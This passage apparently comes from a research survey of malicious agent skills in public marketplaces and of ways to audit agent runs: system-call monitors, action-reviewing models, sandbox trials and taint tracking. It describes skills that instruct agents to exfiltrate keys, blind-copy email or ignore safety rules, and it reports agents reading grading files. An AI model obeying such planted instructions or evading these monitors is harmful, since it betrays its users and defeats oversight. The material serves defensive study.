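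*Per-component budgets* should make small increases easier to see, for the same reason that separate caps for each kind of task do. Khan tested a related arrangement that divides a budget among sub-agents, and no sub-agent exceeded its share in 180 trials. Deciding which component to charge is harder with tools, because a server can send the agent to other tools, and the extra calls then count against their budgets. One of the attacks Zhang and colleagues built spreads its loop over several tools this way. To charge the right component, the host has to know which one prompted each call.

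The host program can also shorten the history that it resends. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping every reply in full, deleting old replies, and using fixed rules to replace them with short summaries of facts. On tasks where the replies contained bulk that the agent didn't need, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives. On tasks that depended on earlier results, only 2 of 12 succeeded with deletion for each of two providers, compared with 10 of 12 for one and 11 of 12 for the other with summaries. Fixed rules may work less well when the facts a task will need aren't known in advance. Summaries also make each call cheaper without reducing the number of calls, so a server that repeatedly requests another call can still increase the bill.

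## Malicious skills and plugins found in real marketplaces

Researchers built nearly all of the attacks described so far. Criminals have also published large numbers of malicious skills, mostly to steal passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency. Investigators have confirmed only a few cases in which the malicious skill also did the job the user wanted.

### From 98,380 listings to 157 confirmed cases

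Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, examined what skills did when they ran as well as what they contained. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community sites that index skills stored in public GitHub repositories. They then narrowed the collection in three steps:

1. *Pattern search.* They searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads access keys or downloads and runs a program. GPT-5.2 also read the written instructions, looking for manipulation that fixed search patterns would miss. This left 4,287 candidates.
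2. *Trial runs.* They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake access keys as bait, and recorded network traffic, system calls and file changes. In this step 762 skills showed at least one warning sign, such as sending the fake keys to an outside server.
3. *Manual review.* Two researchers independently compared each skill's documentation with its code and logs. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both thought it at least probably was. That left 157 skills, or 0.16% of the original collection.

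Most of the 605 skills that failed the last step were legitimate tools with security functions, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. A suspicious result from a scan, or even from a trial run, is therefore weak evidence of malice.

The true number of malicious skills could be much higher than the 157 confirmed. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. About 1.9% of those reviewed were attacks that the trial runs had missed, which suggests roughly 80 more among all the candidates. But 93.2% contained what the study calls dormant triggers, which had not activated within the 60 seconds allowed for a run. If all of those were malicious, the total would be about 4,000, or 4% of the collection. The study doesn't establish how many were. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

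In the 157 skills, the researchers labelled 632 "vulnerabilities", meaning individual instances of a malicious technique. Of these, 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in executable scripts. One publisher made 85 of the skills from a single template, each imitating a different brand, and those skills contained 370 of the 632 instances. Even if all 370 were in SKILL.md, so were at least 162 of the other 262 (62%), so the concentration in SKILL.md isn't due to that publisher alone.

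A skill's written instructions can contain attacks that don't manipulate the model. The study classes only 209 of the 632 instances as instruction-level attacks, such as telling the agent to ignore its safety rules. The most common technique, with 159 instances, was downloading and running outside code, and an attacker can put the command for that in SKILL.md as easily as in a script. A reviewer who reads only the scripts will miss both instruction-level attacks and download commands written in SKILL.md.

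Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 44% of the skills flagged by the security vendor OX Security contained instructions for agents to send data out, while none ran code at installation.

The registries removed all 157 skills after Liu, Chen and colleagues reported them. The researchers treat the removals as independent validation, but they are fairly weak evidence, since a registry has little reason to keep a skill reported as malicious.

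### ClawHavoc

The best-documented campaign took place on ClawHub, where anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. It posed as a trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket. A few more appeared over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from the account hightower6eu.

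The security company Koi disclosed and named the campaign the next day. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes how a researcher used his own OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. They found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to this campaign. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and automatic updaters, among other things. According to their documentation, users first had to install a helper program. The helper was a trojan on Windows and, on macOS, Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

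One of these skills posed as a tool for Yahoo Finance. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) found that its package contained almost no code and that no antivirus engine flagged it. The malware was on other sites, and the skill only contained instructions for getting it.

In many cases the user carried out the decisive step. Trend Micro describes agents presenting the false setup requirements to their users, who then saw a dialogue box asking for their password. If the user runs the installer in a separate window, even a complete record of the agent's execution path would show the agent reading a skill and passing on the instructions, but not the theft.

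According to Antiy, a security advisory announced on 3 February that the malicious skills were gone. Two days later, Antiy could still access 60 packages from one account, with 14,285 downloads in total. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub then began checking every published skill with VirusTotal, a Google-owned malware-scanning service.

By 16 February ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. OpenClaw deleted them after Unit 42 reported them.

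### Why the counts disagree

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious differ by a factor of about a hundred. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* gives the highest estimate, around 17% of OpenClaw skills in the registry's early weeks. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (2026) found 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills from several marketplaces.

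| Source | Collection | Malicious | Share | Security vendor only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 skills in two indexes, January | 157 | 0.16% | No |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills from major marketplaces | 76 | 1.9% | Yes |
| Koi, first count | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% | Yes |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 skills on ClawHub | 824 | About 7.7% | Yes |
| Antiy | Every package ever listed on ClawHub, to 5 February | 1,184 | Not given | Yes |
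| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills, early weeks | Not given | About 17% | Yes |

Most of the difference between the first and third rows comes from one campaign. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's first count would be 6 of 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the 0.16% in the much larger study. That study's figure would fall to 0.07% without the publisher that imitated 85 brands. Uploading another hundred copies of a skill takes an attacker almost no effort, so these percentages reflect how many skills a few accounts uploaded more than a user's risk of picking a malicious one.

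Research from outside the security industry also found that a few accounts published most of the malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing sites, and 81% came from two accounts. Two accounts published 1,067 of the 1,184 packages in Antiy's count. Antiy's total is higher than Koi's partly because it includes packages that ClawHub had already removed.

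The sources also mean different things by "malicious". Snyk found a critical security issue in 13.4% of skills, seven times the share with a confirmed payload, so the larger figure should not be quoted as a malware rate. VirusTotal said in February that hundreds of the 3,016 skills it had analysed showed malicious characteristics, but that many flagged skills were just carelessly written, with excessive permissions or access keys left in the code. *ClawdPwned* lists 49 skills as likely malicious, including one that collects credit card details and makes purchases by itself. A shopping skill has a legitimate use for card details, so classifying it requires judging its author's intentions.

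The share of malicious skills in a collection also depends on how the collection was assembled. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills. ClawHub sends VirusTotal any new skill that VirusTotal has not seen before, while other people may submit a file because they already suspect it. The malicious share of such a mixture would not be a reliable estimate of the share in any registry.

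Later vendor totals are hard to compare with the early ones. In November the security company Acronis reported more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). Some may be the same skills that Koi and Antiy counted in February.

Vendors that publish these figures often sell protection against the threat or use the announcement to promote a tool, as Koi did with a scanner for ClawHub. Their findings may still be right, and several vendors independently identified the same accounts and malware. Their percentages deserve more caution than their descriptions of individual skills, which other researchers can check against the code.

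### Copies that turned malicious later

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* uses research by the security company Zenity Labs to describe a slower campaign on skills.sh, a registry owned by the web-hosting company Vercel. The attackers first cloned existing skills and published them under similar names. The clones were harmless at this stage, so a review would have found nothing wrong. Once the clones had enough installs, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect access keys, cloud credentials and configuration files, and to send them out with details of the machine. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills after Zenity reported them, but anyone who had already installed one still has to delete it by hand.

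One family of these skills reached more than 1.7 million installs in total, but this counts installations rather than users, and Zenity could not say how many people the attack harmed. Some of the installs must predate the malicious change, and the published account doesn't show how many of those copies later received it. Attackers can also inflate such counts, as HiddenLayer suspected they did with downloads of the fake Privacy Filter.

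OX Security found that 82% of the malicious tool servers in its data were already malicious in the first version it observed. A publisher may not need to update a package to make it malicious later, because a skill can send the agent to outside instructions that the publisher can rewrite. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that the security company AIR demonstrated this weakness with a test skill.

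AIR also uncovered a campaign it calls TrojanPony, which began in July 2026. The attackers copied well-known skills and plugins for Claude Code and advertised the copies as improved versions. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*, a Dutch news report, says the copies largely did what users expected while installing a password stealer on Windows. By 26 November, AIR had found the malware in 487 public repositories. IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) reports that 413 of these were surviving copies of the malicious skills. The rest included a fake computer game and repositories that the attackers had broken into. One of the skills was still listed on skills.sh, where three automated scans had passed it.

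### Whether the user's task still succeeded

TrojanPony comes much closer than most of ClawHavoc to the pattern of a correct result reached by an altered path, because its copies largely did what they advertised.

One example in the 157-skill study is an email skill that tells the agent to blind-copy outgoing messages to the attacker without asking or telling the user. The messages still reach their intended recipients.

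The other is a clone of a skill for making presentations. It adds three lines to the original's 484 lines of instructions. The new lines instruct the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploads the user's file to an outside server. The clone keeps the original instructions, so the presentation should turn out the same. This is probably the closest known case to a functional counterfeit.

Koi's first audit found two Polymarket search skills with several hundred lines of apparently working code. One added line gave the attacker remote control of the machine whenever the user ran a search. A weather skill called rankaj sent out the file where OpenClaw stored its access keys. According to Antiy, it also fetched real weather data from a public service.

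In 2025, postmark-mcp, a tool server for sending email, reportedly delivered its users' messages but also copied them to a third party. If so, it did much the same thing as the email skill, before the skill format existed.

| Case | Forbidden effect | Did the task succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Email skill | Copied messages to the attacker | Very probably |
| Cloned presentation skill | Uploaded the user's file | Very probably |
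| Two Polymarket skills | Gave the attacker remote control | Probably |
| Weather skill | Sent out access keys | Probably |
| TrojanPony copies | Installed a password stealer | Largely, according to news reports |
| postmark-mcp | Copied messages to a third party | Reportedly |
| Clones on skills.sh | Sent out credentials | Unknown after the change |
| 335 ClawHavoc skills | Led users to install malware | Often doubtful |

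The verdicts in the last column are based mainly on what the code and instructions contained, not on comparisons with honest alternatives like those Xu and colleagues ran.

Of the 341 skills in Koi's first count, less than 1% have a documented working function (the two Polymarket skills and the weather skill). The true share is uncertain because investigators were looking for malware and had little reason to test whether a skill also worked as advertised. Even a skill with no useful code may appear to work, because a capable agent may complete the task, such as summarizing a video, with its other tools.

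A malicious skill can give the user a correct result and cause harm only in a later run. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes skills that change what an agent will do the next time it starts. To catch such a skill, a check of the first run would have to detect the changed setting or memory file.

### Deliberate cost inflation

There appears to be no documented case of a marketplace skill or plugin that deliberately lengthened an agent's work to raise its user's costs. The nearest cases are thefts of computing power by cryptocurrency miners, which run alongside the user's task without adding steps to it. ESET's *Security in AI agent platforms* describes skills that led to the installation of a miner, and the skills that Acronis counted also delivered miners.

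In another related case, the security company Symantec set up a decoy AI service, and an attacker's agent tried to take it over. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that the campaign used hijacked AI systems to find further victims and install miners, with the victims paying for the tokens. But the attacker got in through exposed services, not through a component that someone had installed, and used the tokens for their own work.

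Motive may explain the difference. Attackers profit directly from a stolen wallet or a mining program, whereas the money wasted on an inflated path goes to the company that runs the model. Inflation makes more sense for someone who wants to harm a competitor or a particular organization, and who therefore has less reason to fill a public registry with hundreds of copies.

The absence of cases is also weak evidence that inflation doesn't happen, because the studies weren't designed to find it. None of the 14 patterns in the 157-skill study concerns needless work. Guo and colleagues have a category for resource abuse, but they define it as cryptocurrency mining, attacks that flood a service with traffic, and programs that copy themselves until the machine stops responding. A skill that asked for three unnecessary but harmless checks would probably not fit any pattern or category in either study.

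## Auditing the path: what to record and how to judge it

Several malicious skills in real marketplaces did their harm through a script or a downloaded program, whose actions did not appear in the model's context. An auditor therefore has to choose a record of the run that covers such actions before choosing how to judge the run.

### Three records of the same run

A coding agent normally saves a *transcript* of each session, with the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the replies. The harness can also report events, such as the loading of a skill or the failure of a command, to other programs through hooks. These reports make up the *harness log*. At a lower level, the operating system handles every request to start a program, open a file or connect to a host. Monitoring software can record these requests, called *system calls*, regardless of which program made them.

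*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that runs an agent in a small virtual machine and records the system calls and network connections of every process the agent starts. In one run, an agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. The transcript shows a single action, in which the agent ran a few lines of code to look up seven titles. The system record shows that this code connected to the reference database Crossref 35 times. In an attack the researchers constructed, a skill contains an instruction to run a script before reporting the results. The transcript shows one command that ended without an error, while the system calls show the script opening a private key and connecting to an outside server.

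A system record has gaps too. It shows that a process opened a file and then contacted a host, but not necessarily what the process sent. If the agent uses a tool server on another machine, the local record ends at the connection. The record also doesn't include the reason for each step, so an auditor still needs the transcript.

| Record | What it shows | What it misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
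| Transcript | Requests, reasoning, tool calls, replies | What a program does after the agent starts it | Any program with the user's rights, if the file is on the same machine |
| Harness log | Loaded skills, errors, token use | The same, and any event the harness doesn't report | The same |
| System events | Programs started, files opened, hosts contacted | Reasons, much of the content, work on remote servers | A program with administrator rights on the monitored machine |

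The last column matters because a malicious script normally runs with the user's rights. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks with today's agents and found no counterpart for 65, including an audit log that the audited program cannot change. Agents write their own logs, and in experiments Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all loaded a forged record from a saved session and treated it as a message from the user. All three also accepted a time that a tool had returned, so an agent's statement about when something happened is weak evidence. A background task may also still be running after it is reported as stopped. The experiments tested whether protections exist and did not measure how often attackers exploit their absence.

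Sending records to a machine that the agent can't write to makes them harder to falsify. AgentSpy collects its log inside the virtual machine and copies it out after the run. A component that gained administrator rights there might alter the log before it is copied, although one of AgentSpy's rules is meant to detect programs that gain privileges.

### What a missing entry means

Even an accurate log can mislead an auditor who doesn't know what it can record. In *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents*, Gao (2026) ran three agents 42 times each on tasks that required a skill. For each agent, 24 runs contained a planted failure, such as a missing file, 6 were clean, and 12 tested conflicting or missing evidence about the outcome. Gao then tried to reconstruct the runs from the agents' logs.

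| Agent | Runs where the logs revealed a skill run | Planted failures with a failure-like event | Clean runs with a failure-like event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0 of 42 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 6 |
| OpenCode | 42 of 42 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 6 |
| Qoder | 42 of 42 | 24 of 24 | 6 of 6 |

Codex returned the expected answer in all 42 runs, so it had evidently done the work missing from its logs. Qoder's perfect score on planted failures means little, since the same kind of event appeared in every clean run, and the reconstruction identified the failed stage in only 6 of the 24 cases. These results apply to particular versions of the agents and of Gao's software, and they don't rank the agents by reliability.

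Gao's remedy is to label each claim about a run with the kind of evidence behind it:

- *Observed*: the claim appears directly in a source record or comes from an external check.
- *Derived*: it follows from observed records by a fixed rule.
- *Inferred*: it is an uncertain explanation from a model or a rule of thumb.
- *Experimental*: it is an estimate from a controlled experiment.

In the redaction run, the claim that a process opened letter.txt is observed. If the log links that process to redact.py by its process number, the link is derived. The claim that the script opened the letter to steal it is inferred. The claim that the skill increases the number of network connections is experimental, and testing it requires runs with and without the skill. When a log cannot record a stage, Gao's system marks the stage as unknown rather than failed. Similarly, the absence of an upload from a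 log is evidence that none occurred only if the log would have recorded one.

### Rules over events

The simplest way to judge a record is to search it for events that should never occur. Bühler and colleagues wrote rules that raise an alert when a program does any of the following:

- reads credentials or other secrets;
- changes or deletes files outside the agent's workspace;
- runs from an untrusted location or gains privileges;
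- contacts a host that is not on the task's list.

Each rule checks one system call at a time, and the decision doesn't involve a model. If a task needs an unusual resource, the operator adds it to that task's list of exceptions.

The researchers tested the rules on five malicious skills, one each for data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. They ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model on which such attacks often succeed. It carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the malicious instruction, and the rules detected 14 of these attacks (78%). All four misses involved the backdoor, which added an outside address to a code repository's settings. The change stayed inside the workspace, and no data had left the machine by the end of the run.

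The other 32 runs produced no alerts. The false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, and it could be higher on varied work because the runs covered only five tasks. Monitoring caused no statistically significant slowdown in any of twelve comparisons, but with ten runs on each side, the test could have detected only a large one.

Rules of this kind enforce a list of forbidden effects, so they can catch altered paths but not inflated ones. A rule could limit the number of calls, but like a spending cap, it would have trouble with long legitimate tasks.

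### A model that reviews each action

A rule can't distinguish a justified refund from a fraudulent one if both go through the same permitted tool. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent reconciling a shop's refunds. Text planted in a tool's reply claimed that an earlier refund had never reached the customer. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, believed the claim and paid another $3,612.59. The rest of its report was complete.

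Their method reviews an action just before it takes effect:

1. It selects messages and tool calls that could affect another system, leave a lasting change or deliver a result. The potential effect determines the selection, not the name of the tool. This is sensible, because Li, Huang and colleagues found that a file write refused by one tool could go through the shell.
2. A reviewing model receives the user's request, the loaded skills, the permissions and the history up to that point.
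3. The model splits the pending action into parts, such as the operation, the recipient and the amount. For each part, it identifies the source of the value and the text that led the agent to choose it.
4. Ordinary code checks that the passages the model quotes really occur in the history.
5. The method blocks the action if text that an attacker could have written changed a part materially, without support from the user's task. The text must also either have acted as an instruction it had no authority to give or conflict with other evidence.

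The test set contained 479 successful attacks on Claude Code and Codex, each paired with a harmless run of the same task. Together these runs contained 3,112 actions to review, of which 1,140 advanced an attack.

| Reviewing model | Agent under review | Attack actions blocked | Other actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 86.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Codex | 86.0% | 7.7% |
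| GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | 88.9% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 67.9% | 14.0% |

The best existing method with Sonnet 5 blocked less than half of the attack actions and 16% to 33% of the other actions. Even so, a false-block rate of 6% is a considerable nuisance, because runs averaged about three reviewed actions. The Sonnet 5 reviewer would have interrupted 5% to 7% of the harmless runs that changed something and withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of all harmless runs. With GPT-5.5, these ranges rise to 11–16% and 21–38%.

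Users might well have agreed with some of the false blocks. In one group of Codex tasks, the user had forbidden the agent to create files, but the installed skill required it to write one. The researchers counted the resulting actions as acceptable because no attacker had caused them. GPT-5.5 blocked 86 of these 91 actions, and Sonnet 5 blocked 31.

The detection rates may not carry over to other attacks. The test set included only successful attacks, and the researchers replayed recorded runs instead of intervening in live ones. No attack targeted the reviewer, even though it reads material that an attacker may have written. Detection was also much weaker in code review, at 33% to 78%, often because the reviewer failed to connect the agent's final message with a report that the attack had corrupted.

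The way the record is presented can also affect a model's judgement. In a diagnostic test by Gao, a Qwen model that read raw events reported a failure in all 18 clean runs, but it reported none when the same events were arranged by stage. A second model, DeepSeek V4, completed only 228 of 378 requests, and most of the rest timed out. An operator therefore has to decide what happens when the reviewer gives no verdict. In their scoring, Liu, Han and colleagues let the action through in such cases. Waiting for a verdict would be safer but could halt legitimate work.

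Reviewing an action involves up to three stages that use a model, in addition to the agent's own model calls. The method can catch an altered path if the agent itself composes the forbidden action, for example by adding an attacker's address to an email. It is a poor defence against a functional counterfeit, because the researchers assume that tools work as described, and the agent's own tool call looks legitimate. It also misses most inflated paths, because it does not review steps that only read something, such as checks of disk space or system load.

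### The steps a skill prescribes

Another possible standard is the skill's own procedure. *SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang et al., 2026) uses it to make agents more reliable. A model converts the skill's instructions into a list of steps and their dependencies, and adds lessons from earlier successful and failed runs. During a run, a hook inspects each action before the agent carries it out. If the action belongs to a step whose prerequisites are incomplete, the hook blocks it and reports what is missing. The hook also prevents the agent from finishing until all required steps are done.

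In one example, an agent comparing economic data skipped the step that converts quarterly and annual figures to the same frequency. The hook sent the agent back, and it completed the step before continuing.

On 15 skills, the average success rate rose from 62.6% to 77.7%, with 7.8% more model calls and 8.7% more tokens. The gain is large, but the choice of skills favoured the method, because the researchers started from 87 benchmark tasks and kept only skills that all four tested combinations of agent and model had used successfully at least once.

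Lu and colleagues did not design this method to find malicious skills, so it has no detection or false-alarm rate for them. They assume the skill's instructions are correct. The method could therefore enforce an inflated path if the skill is untrusted, such as the needless health checks in the redaction example. It also allows any action that matches neither a step nor a known failure, so an extra upload would usually pass.

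The comparison could be more useful after someone has reviewed the procedure. An action that matches none of the approved steps would then deserve attention, but it would still be weak evidence of an attack, because agents often ignore parts of a skill even when they haven't been compromised. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 task-model combinations in which all three runs passed every test. In 15 of them (17%), at least one run reached its result without some or all of the skill's guidance.

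### Comparison with clean runs

Comparing runs with and without a component doesn't require the component's instructions to be correct. AgentSpy has a way to measure how similar two runs are. It counts the commands each run executed, the files it opened and the hosts it contacted. Within each kind of resource, it converts the counts to proportions. If p(r) is the proportion for resource r in run a and q(r) the proportion in run b, their similarity is

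sim(a, b) = Σ min(p(r), q(r)) / Σ max(p(r), q(r)).

The result is 1 if both runs used the same resources in the same proportions and 0 if they shared none. AgentSpy averages this result over the three kinds of resource.

Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models. With GPT-5.6 Terra, sets of three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.30 for sets that mixed in runs of a very different task. Across all three models, the unmixed sets scored higher in 92.2% of comparisons. The measure can distinguish different tasks, but finding a single forbidden effect within the same task is harder.

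Suppose a clean run opens n files once each, and a component adds one access to another file. The similarity for files is then n/(n + 2), which is 0.60 for 3 files but 0.94 for 30. A single stolen file therefore affects the score less in a longer run, where its effect is smaller than the variation between repeated clean runs. Because the score compares proportions, it also stays at 1 if a component makes the agent do everything twice. An auditor who suspects an inflated path should compare raw counts and token use.

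The list of differences is more informative than the score. Two of the researchers read these lists for the 88 successful combinations and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 (18%). The agent had contacted services it had no reason to use in eight, read the benchmark's grading files in six, and explored its surroundings in five, with some combinations showing more than one of these. No attacker was involved, so attributing an unrelated action in one run to a newly installed skill requires repeated runs for comparison.

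This comparison can reveal both altered and inflated paths when it uses a system-level record. No study here has measured how often it detects malicious components or raises false alarms about honest ones. It also requires a lot of computation and time. The experiment with 77 tasks used about 2 billion tokens and 65 hours of agent time with three repetitions per task, and detecting small effects takes many more repetitions. The method therefore suits components that many people will use or that have already raised suspicion.

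### Trial runs before installation

A registry or an employer can also run a skill in a sandbox before anyone installs it. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) describes SkillDetonate, which does this in one agent session. When the skill requests a sensitive file, such as one containing access keys, the sandbox returns a meaningless marker and tracks it through the run with labels. If the skill writes further instructions for itself, the agent carries those out too. SkillDetonate flags the skill as malicious if marked data goes to an unapproved host, if the skill writes outside permitted folders, or if it installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

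Its three headline figures come from different collections:

- *97% detection* is the average for 150 synthetic malicious skills, each tested in its original form and two disguised forms (98.0%, 96.7% and 95.3%). On a fourth form, which another group had devised, the rate was 89.3%.
- *87% detection* is the average over the same three kinds of version for 622 malicious skills from real marketplaces.
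- *2% false alarms* represents 3 alarms on 150 benign samples from the synthetic benchmark, apparently 50 skills in three forms. The true rate for such samples could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 6%.

The 87% detection rate is the most relevant one for a registry, but the 622 skills are not 622 independent attacks. They come from MalSkillBench, where two accounts published most of the malicious skills. The researchers also excluded skills whose effects they couldn't reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. The study doesn't report a false-alarm rate for ordinary marketplace skills. That rate could be higher than 2%, because many legitimate skills write files or contact services that a general list would not permit.

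Each trial took about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens. At that rate, testing a collection of 98,380 skills would take 174 days on one machine, or less than two days on a hundred. This is feasible for a large registry that tests each version once.

Most of the missed skills went undetected because the agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out, which left nothing to observe. Help Net Security adds that an attacker could use the skill's text to steer the agent away from the harmful step during the trial. The sandbox could also miss the theft of an outside file that is not on its sensitive list, because it tells the skill that the file doesn't exist. For example, a counterfeit redaction skill that steals only the letter it is redacting would find no letter to steal, unless the operator had put the letter on the list.

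A trial designed for each skill can reduce both problems. In *Runtime Skill Audit*, Lan and Xiao (2026) give the example of a skill that organizes files and quietly selects some to send away "for review". It looks harmless unless the folder contains a file with access keys. Their method uses a model to identify which files, tools or services a skill might misuse, then writes plausible user requests and creates the necessary files and dummy credentials. If the first attempt fails for technical reasons, the method repairs the setup and tries again. It judges the skill by the record of the run, and counts a harmful instruction as evidence against the skill even if the agent refused to follow it.

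In a test on 50 malicious and 50 benign skills, this method detected 88% of the malicious ones and falsely flagged 8% of the benign ones. The most accurate scanner that only read the files detected 70% and falsely flagged 12%. A version of that scanner that added a language model's judgement detected 98%, but falsely flagged 90%. The 88% isn't directly comparable with SkillDetonate's 87% because the two studies tested different skills.

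Both methods are meant to detect altered paths. An operator could record calls and tokens in the same trial, but one run would provide little evidence about whether the skill inflates the path. *COREDSKILL* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that current audits detect harm less often when it is spread over several skills, which is a further weakness of testing skills one at a time.

### Why most alarms would be false

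If far fewer than 2% of skills are malicious, a detector with a 2% false-alarm rate will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a registry tests the 98,380 skills from the marketplace study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, and the 157 confirmed cases are the only malicious ones. SkillDetonate's 87.3% detection rate for real skills would give 0.873 × 157 ≈ 137 true alarms. The remaining 98,223 skills would produce 0.02 × 98,223 ≈ 1,964 false ones. Only 137 of the 2,101 alarms, or 6.5%, would be true.

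The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which the study could estimate only roughly.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 137 | 5,893 | 2.3% |
| 2% | 137 | 1,964 | 6.5% |
| 0.5% | 137 | 491 | 22% |
| 0.14% | 137 | 138 | 50% |

Even if the method caught all 157 malicious skills at a 2% false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true would rise only to 7.4%. The share would be much higher if the collection contained several thousand malicious skills, which the marketplace study could not rule out. But most of those would have dormant triggers, which a short trial is likely to miss.

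The test is still useful. About 1 in 630 of all skills is malicious, compared with about 1 in 4,800 of those that pass, and reviewers can concentrate on the 2,101 it flags. But a registry that automatically deleted every flagged skill would remove about 14 benign ones for each malicious one.

A second test can reduce the reviewers' work. If the registry applied Lan and Xiao's method to the flagged skills, and the two tests' errors were unrelated, about 121 true alarms and 157 false ones would remain, so 43% of the alarms would be true. The real share would probably be lower, because both tests can flag legitimate skills that handle passwords or probe networks. Many such skills looked suspicious in the marketplace study's trial runs.

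False alarms are a bigger problem when a reviewer checks every action during ordinary use. If 1 action in 1,000 advances an attack, and the reviewer catches 86% of those actions but wrongly blocks 6% of the rest, only about 1 in 70 blocks stops an attack. The other 69 would interrupt users in the middle of their work, whereas a registry has to resolve a false alarm only once for each version of a skill.

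## Tracing which component caused an action

*Run-time provenance* is a record of which content or component caused an action or supplied an argument. It matters because the same email to an unfamiliar address is harmless if the user typed the address, but alarming if the agent found it in a stranger's file. Liu, Han and colleagues had a model infer provenance from the history of a run. Other systems record it during the run, and some use the record to block actions.

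### Three questions about one email

Suppose a user asks an agent to write a sales report and email it to her manager. She has installed a reporting skill, and one of the skill's files gives an address for finished reports. The agent sends the report to that address. An auditor can ask three questions about the email:

- *Where did the argument's value come from?* The address came from the skill's file.
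- *Which text prompted the call?* The user's request did, since she asked for an email.
- *Did that source have the authority to cause it?* The user authorized an email to her manager, and the skill had no authority to substitute another recipient.

The answers can vary independently, as three versions of the story show.

| Situation | Source of the address | What prompted the email | Authorized? |
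|---|---|---|---|
| The user names her manager, but the agent uses the skill's address | Skill | User | No |
| The user wants only a report, but the skill tells the agent to email it to her manager | User's contacts | Skill | No |
| The user asks the agent to submit the report to the skill's delivery service | Skill | User | Probably |

A system that tracks only where values come from would miss the unrequested email to the manager, because the address is genuine. It would also flag the delivery to the service the user chose.

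### How a language model loses the labels

*Taint tracking* labels data by origin at a *source*, follows the labels as the data moves, and checks them at a *sink*, an operation that could do harm. Tracking is manageable in an ordinary program because each instruction has known inputs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how labels combine. A confidentiality label can be the set of people allowed to read something. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla another, then only Ben may read a text that draws on both, since {Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Carla} = {Ben}. Integrity labels combine similarly, so a combined value is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input.

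Any word a language model writes may depend on anything in its context, and there are no program instructions to show which parts it used. A cautious system can give everything the model writes the strictest label of anything the model has read. But once the agent has opened one untrusted web page, every later tool-call argument counts as untrusted, even an address the user typed. A more permissive system can compare strings and label an argument only if it contains text from a labelled source. This lets more work continue but misses paraphrases. For example, if a confidential note says that a merger will be announced on 4 May, an email about "a deal going public early next month" gets no label because no text matches.

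Badhe and Tiwari tested a monitor that combines taint tracking with a permission check before each tool call. Their attacks called tools without permission, moved sensitive data to untrusted places, or combined harmless skills into a harmful sequence. Every attack succeeded without the monitor, and 23.0% succeeded with it. The monitor blocked 87.0% of unauthorized calls and tracked sensitive data correctly in 66.67% of cases. The 87.0% and the 23.0% add up to more than 100%, so the first is presumably a share of calls and the second a share of whole attacks.

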